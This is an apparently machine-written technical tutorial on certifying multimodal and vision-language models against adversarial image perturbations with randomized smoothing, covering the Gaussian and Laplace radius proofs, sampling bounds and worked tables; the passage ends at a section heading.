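# Certified robustness of multimodal models through randomized smoothing and noise in embeddings

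## What a robustness certificate promises for a model that reads images and text

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a machine-learning model's output will keep a stated property, such as its label, under any change to the input up to a stated size. The certificate also specifies how that size is measured. Randomized smoothing is a method for producing such proofs for large neural networks. It runs a network on many copies of an input, each with different random noise added, and takes the most common answer or the average output. When the most common answer wins by a larger majority, the proof covers larger changes. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers in 2018 and 2019 and have since applied it to vision-language models, which take images and text and return text, a label or a similarity score.

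### Adversarial perturbations and their size

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that a person would hardly notice, chosen by an attacker to change the model's output. In the standard example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) moved the pixel values of a panda photograph up or down by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The picture looked the same, but the image classifier GoogLeNet changed its label from panda to gibbon.

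One explanation for why tiny changes can fool a model is that they add up. Take a model that multiplies each input number by a weight and sums the results. If an attacker shifts each of *n* numbers by ε, always in the direction that increases the sum, and the weights have average size *m*, the sum rises by ε·*m*·*n*. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, so the total can be large even when no single change is visible. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, which is why a network can withstand a lot of random noise but fail on a much smaller change chosen by an attacker.

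Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, give the formal version: *x′* is an adversarial example for *x* when the distance between them is at most ε and the model's outputs differ. The distance is a choice, and four norms are in common use:

- ℓ0 is the number of entries that change, by however much. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, give the example of a sticker in a self-driving car's field of view.
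- ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes.
- ℓ2 is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of squares.
- ℓ∞ is the largest single change. A shift in lighting, which alters every pixel a little, can be small in this norm.

The panda attack has an ℓ∞ size of 0.007. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) illustrates ℓ2 size using pixel values from 0 to 1, where a change of size 1.0 could move one pixel by the full 255 grey levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. An attacker changes text by swapping, adding or deleting words, so the natural measure is the number of these edits.

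### The parts of a vision-language model

*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes the common design of multimodal models. Each kind of input has an encoder that turns it into vectors, a fusion step combines the vectors, and a decoder or output layer produces the result. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The vectors that represent a token, an image or a whole text inside the model are called embeddings.

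Two families of model need different certificates because their outputs differ. Models in the first family score the similarity between images and text. CLIP, the best known of these, has an image encoder and a text encoder that map into one shared space. To classify an image, CLIP embeds a sentence such as "A photo of a {label}" for each candidate label and picks the label whose sentence embedding has the highest cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) with the image embedding (*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, 2026). The output is one label from a fixed list, as with an ordinary classifier.

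Models in the second family answer in text. An image encoder produces visual features, a connecting module converts them into a form that a language model can use, and the language model writes a reply to the image and prompt together. *SGHA-Attack* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the connector in models such as LLaVA as a light projection of one or a few layers, and the one in BLIP-2 as a module that uses learned queries to pick out visual information. Two replies with the same meaning may share no words, so it is not obvious what a vote should count.

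Both families depend on an image encoder, so a change to the pixels that distorts the encoder's features affects everything the model computes from them. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites recent attacks that align an image's features with a target across several encoders at once. These attacks made commercial models, including GPT-4o, give the attacker's chosen caption more than 90% of the time.

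### Surviving an attack and ruling one out

Most defences are empirical, meaning that the evidence for them comes from tests against known attacks. These tests show that undefended models are fragile. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) reports that CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, falls from 68.1% to 0.6% under attack. The best defences it compares restore accuracy to about 60%.

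The recovered figure is harder to interpret because it depends on the attack. *FPT-Noise* (2025) reports a gain of 52 percentage points in average accuracy under attack, but the attacker in that test has the model's weights, does not know that the defence exists, and may change each pixel value by at most 1/255. The strength of the attack matters as much as the attacker's knowledge. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) tests TTE, an earlier defence that transforms the image at test time. TTE had the highest accuracy of the methods tested on clean images, but its accuracy under attack fell to single digits at a budget of 4/255 and nearly to zero at 16/255. A good result in such a test means only that one attack failed at one strength. Cohen and colleagues note that later, stronger attacks broke many defences that once looked sound.

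A certificate replaces the search for attacks with a proof that none exists within the perturbation budget, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Some methods construct this proof by computing intervals of possible values through the network layer by layer, which ties them to particular architectures and takes far more computation as networks grow. Smoothing only requires running the network and observing its outputs, which is a decisive advantage for models with billions of parameters.

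### Why a vote over noisy copies is stable

The smoothed model is a new function built from the original network, which is called the base model. It adds random noise to every pixel value, runs the base model, repeats this many times with fresh noise, and returns the most common answer.

A small change to an image can completely change the base model's answer, because that answer depends on the image alone. The smoothed model instead takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image. If an attacker shifts the image slightly, the distribution of noisy copies shifts with it but still overlaps almost entirely with the original distribution. As Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) write in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, "a small shift cannot change a distribution much." The vote therefore barely changes.

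"Small" here means small compared with σ, the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise in each pixel value. If the shift has an ℓ2 length of one tenth of σ, no answer's share of the vote can change by more than four percentage points, whatever the base model is and whatever direction the attacker picks. An answer with 90% of the vote therefore keeps at least 86% and still wins. Larger shifts can change more votes, and the guarantee no longer applies once a shift is large enough that the leading answer could lose its majority.

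The certificate applies only to the smoothed model. The base model is as fragile as before, so running it once on an image without added noise gives no protection. Practitioners cannot compute a neural network's exact vote shares, so they estimate them from a finite sample and accept a small probability of error, which Cohen and colleagues set at 0.1%.

### Certified radius and certified accuracy

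The certified radius at an input is the largest change, measured in a stated norm, that the certificate covers there. It grows with the winning answer's share of the vote, from almost zero for a bare majority to large for a near-unanimous vote. If no answer has a clear majority, the procedure abstains. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the radius for any distance that suits the task, including the number of changed tokens, so the idea applies to text as well as images.

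Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the smoothed model answers correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. Cohen and colleagues measured it on 500 ImageNet test images, choosing the best noise level for each radius. Certified accuracy was 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0.

The figure of 49% means that no attack of ℓ2 length below 0.5 can push accuracy on those images under 49%, apart from a small sampling error. This is a lower bound on accuracy under attack, whereas an attack test gives an upper bound, because a better attack might reduce accuracy further, so the two kinds of figure are not directly comparable. Certifying larger radii requires more noise, which lowers accuracy even without an attack. On unattacked images, the smoothed model was right 67% of the time when σ was 0.25, 57% when it was 0.50, and 44% when it was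 1.00.

Lecuyer and colleagues saw two uses for certificates. One is this lower bound on accuracy. The other is to let a system act only on predictions whose certified radius is large enough and pass the rest to a person.

### When the input may already come from an attacker

Using a certificate on a deployed model requires more care than using it on a test set, where the images are clean and the correct labels are known. The image a deployed model receives may already have been altered, and the user computes the certificate at that image.

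Suppose the certified radius around the received image is *R*. The smoothed model provably gives the same answer for every image within distance *R* of the received one. If the unaltered original is among them, the attacker's change did not alter the model's answer. The proof does not cover the original if the attacker moved the image further than *R*.

A certificate does not show that the answer is correct, since the smoothed model may have been wrong about the original input too. It also does not show that the image is clean. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, stress that the radius bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different label, and that an adversarial image can have its own certificate if the attacker has pushed it far enough into the wrong class. Their extreme example is a classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75 for every possible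 input, which makes it useless even though it certifies every input.

From this, Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates risk being "security theater" and that the only reliable, actionable signal is the absence of a certificate. The second claim seems too strong, because they also grant that the label stays constant if the attacker cannot exceed the certified budget, and some deployers have reason to assume such a limit. The objection still holds for deployers who have no reason to assume one.

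### From differential privacy to a tight radius

The proofs began in work on differential privacy, which adds randomness to a computation on a database so that changing one record barely alters the distribution of results. In February 2018 Lecuyer and colleagues observed that the same idea applies to robustness if one treats an image as the database and its pixels as the records. Their system, PixelDP, used Gaussian noise for ℓ2 guarantees and Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, for ℓ1 guarantees. It worked with Inception, a large ImageNet classifier, whereas earlier certified defences had handled only small networks. It reached about 60% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1.

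The radii were smaller than they needed to be. Later that year, *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) obtained larger ℓ2 radii by measuring the gap between the two noise distributions with Rényi divergence, a quantity from information theory. It also gave an ℓ1 bound for Laplace noise. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues proved a tight ℓ2 radius for Gaussian noise. No valid proof can certify a larger ℓ2 ball from the base model's vote shares alone, because for any longer perturbation there is some base model with the same vote shares for which the answer changes.

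### Four questions for any certificate

A robustness certificate always covers a smoothed function, but that function differs between certificates for vision-language models. With CLIP it may be the predicted label. Seferis and colleagues certify the verdict of an oracle, a second model that sorts written answers into classes such as harmful and harmless, so the wording of an answer can change as long as its class does not. Xia and colleagues certify that an encoder's averaged features stay close in direction to the original ones. The function also determines which inputs may vary. Seferis and colleagues hold the prompt fixed, so their proof does not cover attacks on the text. Delattre and colleagues study cases where an image and a caption are each safe alone but unsafe together, so separate proofs for image and text do not amount to a joint proof.

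The certified radius is a distance between images if the noise is added to the pixels. If the noise is added to an embedding, the radius is a distance between embeddings, and it applies to images only with a bound on how much the earlier layers can amplify a change to the input. Lecuyer and colleagues already allowed noise after the first layer or deeper, but advised adding it early because such bounds loosen with every layer.

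How much a certified radius covers depends on the norm in which it is measured. On a 224 × 224 colour image, an ℓ∞ attack that changes every value by 1/255, or about 0.004, makes a change of ℓ2 length 1.5. An ℓ2 certificate of radius 0.5 covers such uniform changes only up to a third of one grey level, so it does not cover even the weakest budget in the CLIP tests above.

A certificate also states the maximum size of the change it covers. For an image, this is a single number, the radius. For a joint certificate over image and text, it is a pair, such as two changed tokens together with an ℓ2 change of 0.5 in the image. Each certificate applies only to the input it was computed for. High certified accuracy on a test set is evidence about similar inputs, but a user who wants a guarantee for a particular image has to compute the radius for that image.

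## Computing a certificate for one image

The radius for an image comes from a theorem that converts the vote shares at that image into a distance, and a sampling procedure that bounds those shares. Cohen and colleagues worked out both for Gaussian noise, and certificates for vision-language models build on them.

### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Write *f* for the base model, which maps an image *x* to one class, and *g* for the smoothed classifier:

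*g*(*x*) = the class *c* with the largest P(*f*(*x* + ε) = *c*), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The last expression means independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ in every pixel value. Call the winning class A and its share of the vote p_A, and call the runner-up B and its share p_B. The theorem states that *g* still returns A for every image *x* + δ whose change δ has an ℓ2 length below

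R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, and Φ⁻¹(*p*) grows without limit as *p* approaches 1. With only two classes, p_B equals 1 − p_A and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The theorem holds for any *f*, even a random one, so it also covers a model that samples its answers.

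### Why the worst base model is a half-space

To prove the theorem, we fix one change δ. We know only that the base model *f* returns A on a share p_A of the noisy copies of *x*. Among all functions that do this, we find the one that returns A least often on noisy copies of *x* + δ. If A is still that function's most common answer there, it is also the most common answer of *f*.

Noisy copies of the original and noisy copies of the changed image can land on the same points, but not equally often. At a point *z*, the density of copies of *x* + δ divided by the density of copies of *x* is

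exp( δᵀ(*z* − *x*)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) )

This ratio depends only on how far *z* lies from *x* in the direction of δ, and it rises steadily in that direction.

Now build the worst *f* by marking out the region where it answers A. The region has to hold a share p_A of the copies of *x*, and it should hold as few copies of *x* + δ as possible. The way to do that is to fill it with the points where the ratio is lowest and stop when it holds p_A. The result is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ:

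{ *z* : δᵀ(*z* − *x*) ≤ σ‖δ‖Φ⁻¹(p_A) }

The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, guarantees that no other region with the same share of copies of *x* holds a smaller share of copies of *x* + δ. Any such region leaves out some points in the half-space and includes some points outside it, and the two sets have equal probability under the original noise. Every point it includes from outside has a higher ratio than every point it leaves out, so the exchange can only increase the share of copies of *x* + δ that get the answer A.

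What remains is a one-dimensional calculation. Along δ the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the boundary lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from *x*. Moving the image by δ brings the centre of the noise closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖, so A's share falls to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

No base model with the same p_A can fall below this bound. The bound explains the four-point limit for a shift of one tenth of σ. A 50% share, which loses the most, can fall to 46%, while a 90% share keeps at least 88%. With two classes, A keeps its majority as long as the bound exceeds one half, which happens exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

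With more than two classes, the share of the runner-up class B also needs a bound. The same argument in reverse shows that B's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). Requiring A's lower bound to stay above B's upper bound gives the general formula for R, which has a factor of one half because a single shift may lower A's share and raise B's at the same time.

### What "tight" means

The half-spaces in the proof also show that the radius is tight, because they describe a base model that has the given vote shares and fails just beyond R. For shares of 99% and 1%, the tight formula gives a radius of 2.33σ, compared with 0.55σ for the older PixelDP bound as Cohen and colleagues restate it.

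Tightness applies to the set of all base models with the same vote shares, so a particular model may be much more robust than its certificate. If *f* is a two-class linear classifier, smoothing does not change its answers, and R equals the true distance to the decision boundary. By contrast, Cohen and colleagues construct a one-dimensional classifier that answers "no" inside a narrow band around zero and "yes" everywhere else. With σ = 1 and a band from −0.61 to 0.61, "yes" wins 54% of the vote at the centre, which certifies a radius of 0.1. The band never captures a majority of the noise, wherever the input moves, so the smoothed classifier answers "yes" for every input and its true radius is infinite.

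The loss comes from the shape of the decision boundary, which cannot be inferred from a single vote share. In *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) studied this for noise drawn uniformly from a ball. They proved that for sharply curved boundaries in high dimensions, the guaranteed share can fall towards zero while the true share stays close to one. They also derived a test for real models. Wherever the certificate is exact, A's share must fall when the ball of noise gets slightly larger. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the share rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images, so the certificates for those images were too small.

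More information about the model can recover some of the loss. Ettedgui and colleagues probe the base model with several noise distributions without changing the smoothed classifier, but the number of distributions they need generally grows exponentially with the dimension. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann, 2022) uses known symmetries of the model. If a 3D point cloud model's output does not depend on the cloud's position, the part of an attack that moves the whole cloud does not count towards the radius. Such symmetries are usually not known for ordinary image models, so failing to certify an image is not evidence that an attack on it exists.

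### The same theorem for averaged scores

An encoder produces features rather than votes, so a natural quantity to protect is a similarity score averaged over noisy copies of the image. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, and Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, independently proved the version of the robustness guarantee that certificates for such scores use.

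Let *h* be any function that gives each image a score between 0 and 1, and let *ĥ*(*x*) be the average of *h*(*x* + ε) over the Gaussian noise. Then the function Φ⁻¹(*ĥ*(*x*)) is 1/σ-Lipschitz, which means that moving the image by δ changes it by at most ‖δ‖/σ. Written as bounds on the averaged score itself:

Φ( Φ⁻¹(*ĥ*(*x*)) − ‖δ‖/σ ) ≤ *ĥ*(*x* + δ) ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹(*ĥ*(*x*)) + ‖δ‖/σ )

Levine and colleagues derive this from the half-spaces above by treating a score of 0.7, for example, as a 70% chance of answering "yes". Salman and colleagues use slopes, showing that among all scores with a given average, the half-space has the steepest averaged version. Applying Φ⁻¹ turns that slope into exactly 1/σ.

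To derive the radius formula, let *h* be 1 where *f* answers A and 0 elsewhere, and define a matching function for B. An attack of length ‖δ‖ lowers Φ⁻¹ of A's share by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raises Φ⁻¹ of B's share by at most the same amount, so it must have length at least R to make the two shares equal.

The transformation by Φ⁻¹ makes large radii possible. Salman and colleagues also bound the slope of *ĥ* without the transformation, but this simpler bound can never certify a radius above 0.63σ, even for a unanimous vote.

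A score on another scale only needs to be rescaled to run from 0 to 1 first. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) does this for a classifier's confidence. Suppose the cosine similarity between an image's features and a reference vector averages 0.8 under noise with σ = 0.5. Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, so the rescaled average is 0.9. After any change of ℓ2 length 0.25, the rescaled average is at least Φ(1.28 − 0.5) = 0.78, so the average similarity is at least 0.57.

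### From samples to a radius

The formulas need p_A, which the user has to estimate by counting votes. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues, which they call CERTIFY, has four steps:

1. Run *f* on 100 noisy copies of the image and pick the most common class.
2. Run *f* on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often it returns that class.
3. From this count, compute a number L that is below the class's true share with probability at least 1 − α.
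4. If L is above one half, return the class with the radius σΦ⁻¹(L). Otherwise abstain.

The procedure uses 1 − L as an upper bound on the runner-up's probability, p_B, instead of estimating it, because all classes other than the one guessed in the first step together have at most 1 − L of the vote. If that guess is wrong, the procedure will almost always abstain, because a class that is not the true winner has at most half the vote and L will almost always be below one half.

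The bound L comes from the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard method from 1934 for estimating a proportion. If the class received *k* of *n* votes, L is the smallest share *p* for which the probability of *k* or more votes is at least α. Smaller shares are ruled out because they make a count that high too unlikely. L generally has no closed formula, so software computes it numerically.

The error rate α, usually 0.001, is the chance that unlucky sampling puts L above the true share. It applies to each run of the procedure, so on average up to one image in 1,000 may receive a radius that is too large. A figure for a whole test set must allow for such errors. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction that turns a measured certified accuracy of 49% on 500 images into a guarantee of about 48%, with 99.9% confidence. They leave it out of their published figures because it is small.

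#### Why the class needs its own sample

Using the same votes to pick the class and bound its share would take less computation, but the error rate could then exceed α. Suppose two classes each have exactly half the true vote. With 100 votes and α = 0.001, L exceeds one half when a class gets 66 votes or more. For a class fixed in advance, the chance of this is 0.0009. If the procedure instead picks whichever class gets more votes, it issues a false certificate when either class gets 66 or more, so the chance doubles to 0.0018, which is above α.

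One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α among the statements that must all hold at once. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) does this when it bounds every class from a single sample. With α = 0.001 and 1,000 classes, each bound gets an error rate of one in a million. The effect is modest because the required number of samples grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. For a unanimous vote of 100,000 samples at σ = 0.5, the radius falls from 1.91 to 1.82.

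#### Bounding the runner-up as well

Replacing p_B with 1 − L discards information when the remaining votes are spread over many classes. Suppose the true shares are 40% for A and at most 10% for any other class. The one-share formula gives no certificate because A has no majority, but the two-share formula gives a radius of 0.51σ.

Cohen and colleagues defend the shortcut by observing that the remaining votes usually go to a single runner-up. This seems less true at high noise levels. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, compared the two formulas on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1 and found an average certified radius of 0.50 with one share and 0.61 with two. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also reports that the two-share radius is more accurate at high noise levels, but that its confidence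 intervals need extra care because the two shares depend on each other.

Voráček splits α between a lower bound for A and an upper bound for whichever other class got the most votes. That class may not be the true runner-up, but it received at least as many votes, so its upper bound is at least as high and the certificate stays valid.

#### Averages and early stopping

Clopper-Pearson works for yes-or-no votes. An averaged score between 0 and 1 needs a different interval, such as one from Hoeffding's inequality, and these are often wider. If all of 1,000 samples score exactly 1 and α is 0.001, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of 0.941 on the average, while Clopper-Pearson gives 0.993 for 1,000 unanimous votes. Bounding many scores at once widens the intervals further. Levine and colleagues certify saliency maps, which assign an importance to each of an image's 150,528 values. With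 50 samples, the margin of error on each importance score was 0.395 on a scale from 0 to 1, which made the certificates useless. They needed 8,192 samples to reduce it to 0.031. Empirical Bernstein intervals, which use the measured variance, are narrower when the scores vary little.

The number of samples also has to be fixed in advance. If someone finds L too low and draws more samples to recompute it, the total probability of error can exceed α. Voráček replaces the interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all hold at the same time with probability 1 − α, so sampling can stop as soon as the answer is clear. This method needed an average of 531 samples to decide whether a CIFAR-10 image was robust at a radius of 0.5, compared with 1,976 for an earlier adaptive method.

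#### Getting an answer without a radius

A deployed system that needs only the predicted class can use a faster procedure, PREDICT. It takes a vote and returns the winner if a statistical test shows a clear lead over the second class, and otherwise abstains. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and 100 samples, Cohen and colleagues report that PREDICT took 0.15 seconds per image, was right on 65% of images and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 samples, it abstained on 1%.

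The certificate covers *g*, the exact majority vote, so it does not rule out abstentions when the vote is estimated from samples. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can push A's share down to slightly more than half. With few samples, the system will then often abstain, though it will almost never return a wrong answer. If abstentions matter, the remedy is to certify a smaller radius within which A keeps a larger majority.

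### A worked example

Take σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, and suppose that every one of *n* noisy copies gets the same class. If the true share is *p*, the chance of *n* agreeing votes is *p*ⁿ, so the Clopper-Pearson bound is the share at which *p*ⁿ equals α:

L = α^(1/*n*)

For *n* = 100 this is 0.933. Φ⁻¹(0.933) is 1.50, and multiplying by σ gives a radius of 0.75. No outcome of 100 votes can give a larger radius, even if the smoothed classifier returns the same class for every possible image.

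The table gives the certified radius for different sample sizes and levels of agreement. The last column shows what the radius would be if the observed share were known to be the true one.

| Votes for the top class | *n* = 100 | *n* = 1,000 | *n* = 10,000 | *n* = 100,000 | Share known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.60 | 1.91 | no limit |
| 99% | 0.67 | 0.99 | 1.11 | 1.14 | 1.16 |
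| 90% | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

Additional samples increase the radius most when the vote is nearly unanimous. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 samples adds 0.02 to the radius at 90% agreement and 0.31 with a unanimous vote. With a unanimous vote, the radius keeps growing as samples are added, but each further step takes ten times as many as the last. A radius of 4σ, which is 2.0 here, takes about 218,000 unanimous votes. Most images fall well short of unanimity, so the average loss from a smaller sample is milder than the first row suggests. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024) calculates this average loss.

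The procedure abstains when the top class wins too few votes. With 100 samples, 65 votes are not enough for a certificate, but with 100,000 samples, about 50.5% of the votes is enough for a very small one.

Voráček shows that the ceiling in the first row can rise slightly. Clopper-Pearson intervals are conservative for large shares because a count can take only *n* + 1 values. Adding a random draw to the calculation makes the error rate exactly α. At *n* = 100, the median draw raises the ceiling from 0.75 to 0.78. No valid interval can do better, so larger radii require more samples or more noise.

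### How noise trades accuracy for radius

The radius is σ multiplied by a function of the top class's vote share, so more noise helps only if the base model still recognises the image. Suppose the top class gets 99% of the vote at σ = 0.25, which gives a radius of 0.58 when the share is known exactly. Doubling σ doubles the radius if the share stays at 99%, but reduces it if the share falls below about 88%.

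The 2019 ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues show the same trade-off over a whole test set. They trained a separate ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on images with each level of noise, because a classifier trained without noise would not classify noisy images consistently. Each entry below is the certified accuracy, in percent, at the given radius. The second column is the ceiling for 100,000 samples.

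| σ | Largest possible radius | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.91 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 12 |

The sudden drops to zero are the sampling ceiling at work. At σ = 0.50, 29% of images have a radius of at least 1.5 and none reach 2.0, because 100,000 votes cannot certify more than 1.91. (The summary table in the paper attributes the 19% at radius 2.0 to σ = 0.50, which the ceiling rules out. The detailed results give σ = 1.00.)

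No single model in the table achieves all of the headline figures. The 49% at radius 0.5 and the 12% at radius 3.0 come from different models, and a deployed system has to use one noise level.

A model can tolerate more noise on higher-resolution images. Averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels halves the standard deviation of the noise, so a model that tolerates σ = 0.5 on small images can be adapted to tolerate σ = 1.0 on images twice as wide and twice as high, which doubles its certified radius. Doubling the radius is less of a gain than it sounds, because the larger image has four times as many pixels, so a change of the same size in every pixel also has twice the ℓ2 length.

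For a given σ and number of samples, these figures can rise only if the base model classifies noisy copies of an image more consistently. Later in 2019, Salman and colleagues kept the same formula and certification procedure but trained the base model on noisy copies of images that they had altered to fool the smoothed classifier. Certified accuracy on ImageNet rose from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5, and from 19% to 28% at radius 2.0.

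## Choosing between Gaussian, Laplace and other noise

Gaussian noise gives a certificate in ℓ2 because its density is the same at all points equally far from the image in Euclidean distance. Noise of a different shape gives a certificate in a different norm. Laplace and uniform noise, for example, give certificates in ℓ1, which suit attacks that change a few pixel values by a lot.

### The Laplace certificate

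Laplace noise adds to each pixel value an independent random number *z* with density exp(−|*z*|/λ)/(2λ). Its standard deviation is √2·λ.

As in the Gaussian proof, we compare how densely the noisy copies of *x* + δ and of *x* fall at a point *z*. The ratio of the two densities is now

exp( (‖*z* − *x*‖₁ − ‖*z* − *x* − δ‖₁)/λ )

By the triangle inequality, the two distances differ by at most ‖δ‖₁, so the density ratio is at most exp(‖δ‖₁/λ) at every point. Integrating this bound over the region where the base model gives a particular answer shows that a shift δ multiplies the probability of that answer by at most the same factor. Gaussian noise has no such bound, because its density ratio grows without limit in the direction of δ.

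The radius follows from applying the cap to the wrong answers. They start with a combined share of 1 − p_A, so after the shift they have at most exp(‖δ‖₁/λ)·(1 − p_A). A keeps its majority while this is below one half, which gives the two-class radius

R = −λ log(2(1 − p_A))

where log is the natural logarithm. *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) reaches the same worst case by a different route, as an optimisation over all possible base models.

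This radius is tight. Suppose the base model answers A unless one pixel value exceeds its original level by R or more. The noise crosses that boundary with probability exactly 1 − p_A. An attacker who uses the whole budget R to raise that value moves the centre of the noise onto the boundary, where the probability of A is one half.

Lecuyer and colleagues had used the same cap in PixelDP but got a smaller radius from it. Their condition, p_A > exp(2‖δ‖₁/λ)·p_B, gives a radius of (λ/2)·log(p_A/p_B). It allows A's share to shrink by a factor of exp(‖δ‖₁/λ) while B's share grows by the same factor. If A has 99% and B has 1%, the factor is about 10 at the edge of the PixelDP radius, so the calculation allows A to fall to 10%. But the wrong answers can only rise from 1% to 10% in total, so A must still have at least 90%.

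Teng, Lee and Yuan published the tight bound in 2019. For more than two classes it is the larger of two terms:

R = max{ (λ/2)·log(p_A/p_B), −λ log(1 − p_A + p_B) }

The first term is the PixelDP radius, and it is larger when the votes are spread over many classes. With 40% for A and 10% for the runner-up, the first term is 0.69λ and the second is 0.36λ. The second term is larger when A dominates the vote, and it reduces to the two-class radius when p_B = 1 − p_A. *TSS* (2020) derives the second term for noise on a single image-transformation parameter. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (2022) extends the whole formula to noise with a different λ for each pixel value, where the smallest λ determines the ℓ1 radius.

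The cap also holds for averaged scores between 0 and 1, which matters for encoders. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) uses it in conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels that should contain the right one with a stated probability.

### Three kinds of noise at the same standard deviation

Uniform noise, the third candidate, draws each value's noise evenly from the range −λ to λ and has standard deviation λ/√3. A single rule gives the ℓ1 radius for all three. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, proved that the tight two-class ℓ1 radius is the level below which the noise in one pixel value falls with probability p_A. (The rule needs independent, symmetric noise with a log-concave density, a class that includes these three.) At a standard deviation of 0.5, the ℓ1 radii are:

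| Share of the top class | Laplace | Gaussian | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| 90% | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| 99% | 1.38 | 1.16 | 0.85 |
| 99.9% | 2.20 | 1.55 | 0.86 |

Laplace noise gives a larger radius than Gaussian noise only when the top class receives more than about 95% of the votes. Its heavy tails keep the radius growing as the vote nears unanimity, so it also has a higher maximum radius for a given number of samples. With 100,000 unanimous votes and α = 0.001, the radius is 3.14 for Laplace noise and 1.91 for Gaussian noise. Uniform noise gives the largest radius when the vote is close, but that radius cannot exceed λ, which is 0.87 here.

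The radii in the Gaussian column also hold in ℓ2. The ℓ2 length of a change never exceeds its ℓ1 size, so the ℓ2 certificate of 1.16 covers every ℓ1 change up to 1.16. Converting an ℓ1 radius to an ℓ2 radius requires dividing it by √*d*, because a change of ℓ2 length *r* in *d* dimensions can have an ℓ1 size of up to *r*√*d*. In an embedding with 768 coordinates, the Laplace radius of 1.38 becomes an ℓ2 radius of 0.05. At a 99% share, replacing Gaussian with Laplace noise therefore raises the ℓ1 guarantee by 19% and cuts the ℓ2 guarantee by 96%.

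The 0.05 figure reflects a loose conversion from ℓ1 to ℓ2 more than a weakness of Laplace noise. The worst case for the conversion is a change spread evenly over all 768 coordinates. Yang and colleagues give an approximate Laplace radius for ℓ∞, λΦ⁻¹(p_A)/√*d*. By that formula, an evenly spread change would need an ℓ2 length of about 0.82 before the answer could flip. This is not an ℓ2 certificate, because other directions might be worse. *UniCR* (2022), which computes radii numerically for many kinds of noise, could not find an ℓ2 radius for Laplace noise when p_A was low. Until someone proves a better bound, a user of the ℓ1 certificate can claim an ℓ2 radius of only 0.05.

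These comparisons hold p_A fixed, but in practice p_A changes with the kind of noise. A model that recognises 99% of the Gaussian copies of an image may recognise more or fewer of the Laplace copies, even at the same standard deviation. The votes have to come from the noise the formula assumes, and a fair comparison needs a base model prepared for each kind of noise.

### Why uniform noise does better for ℓ1

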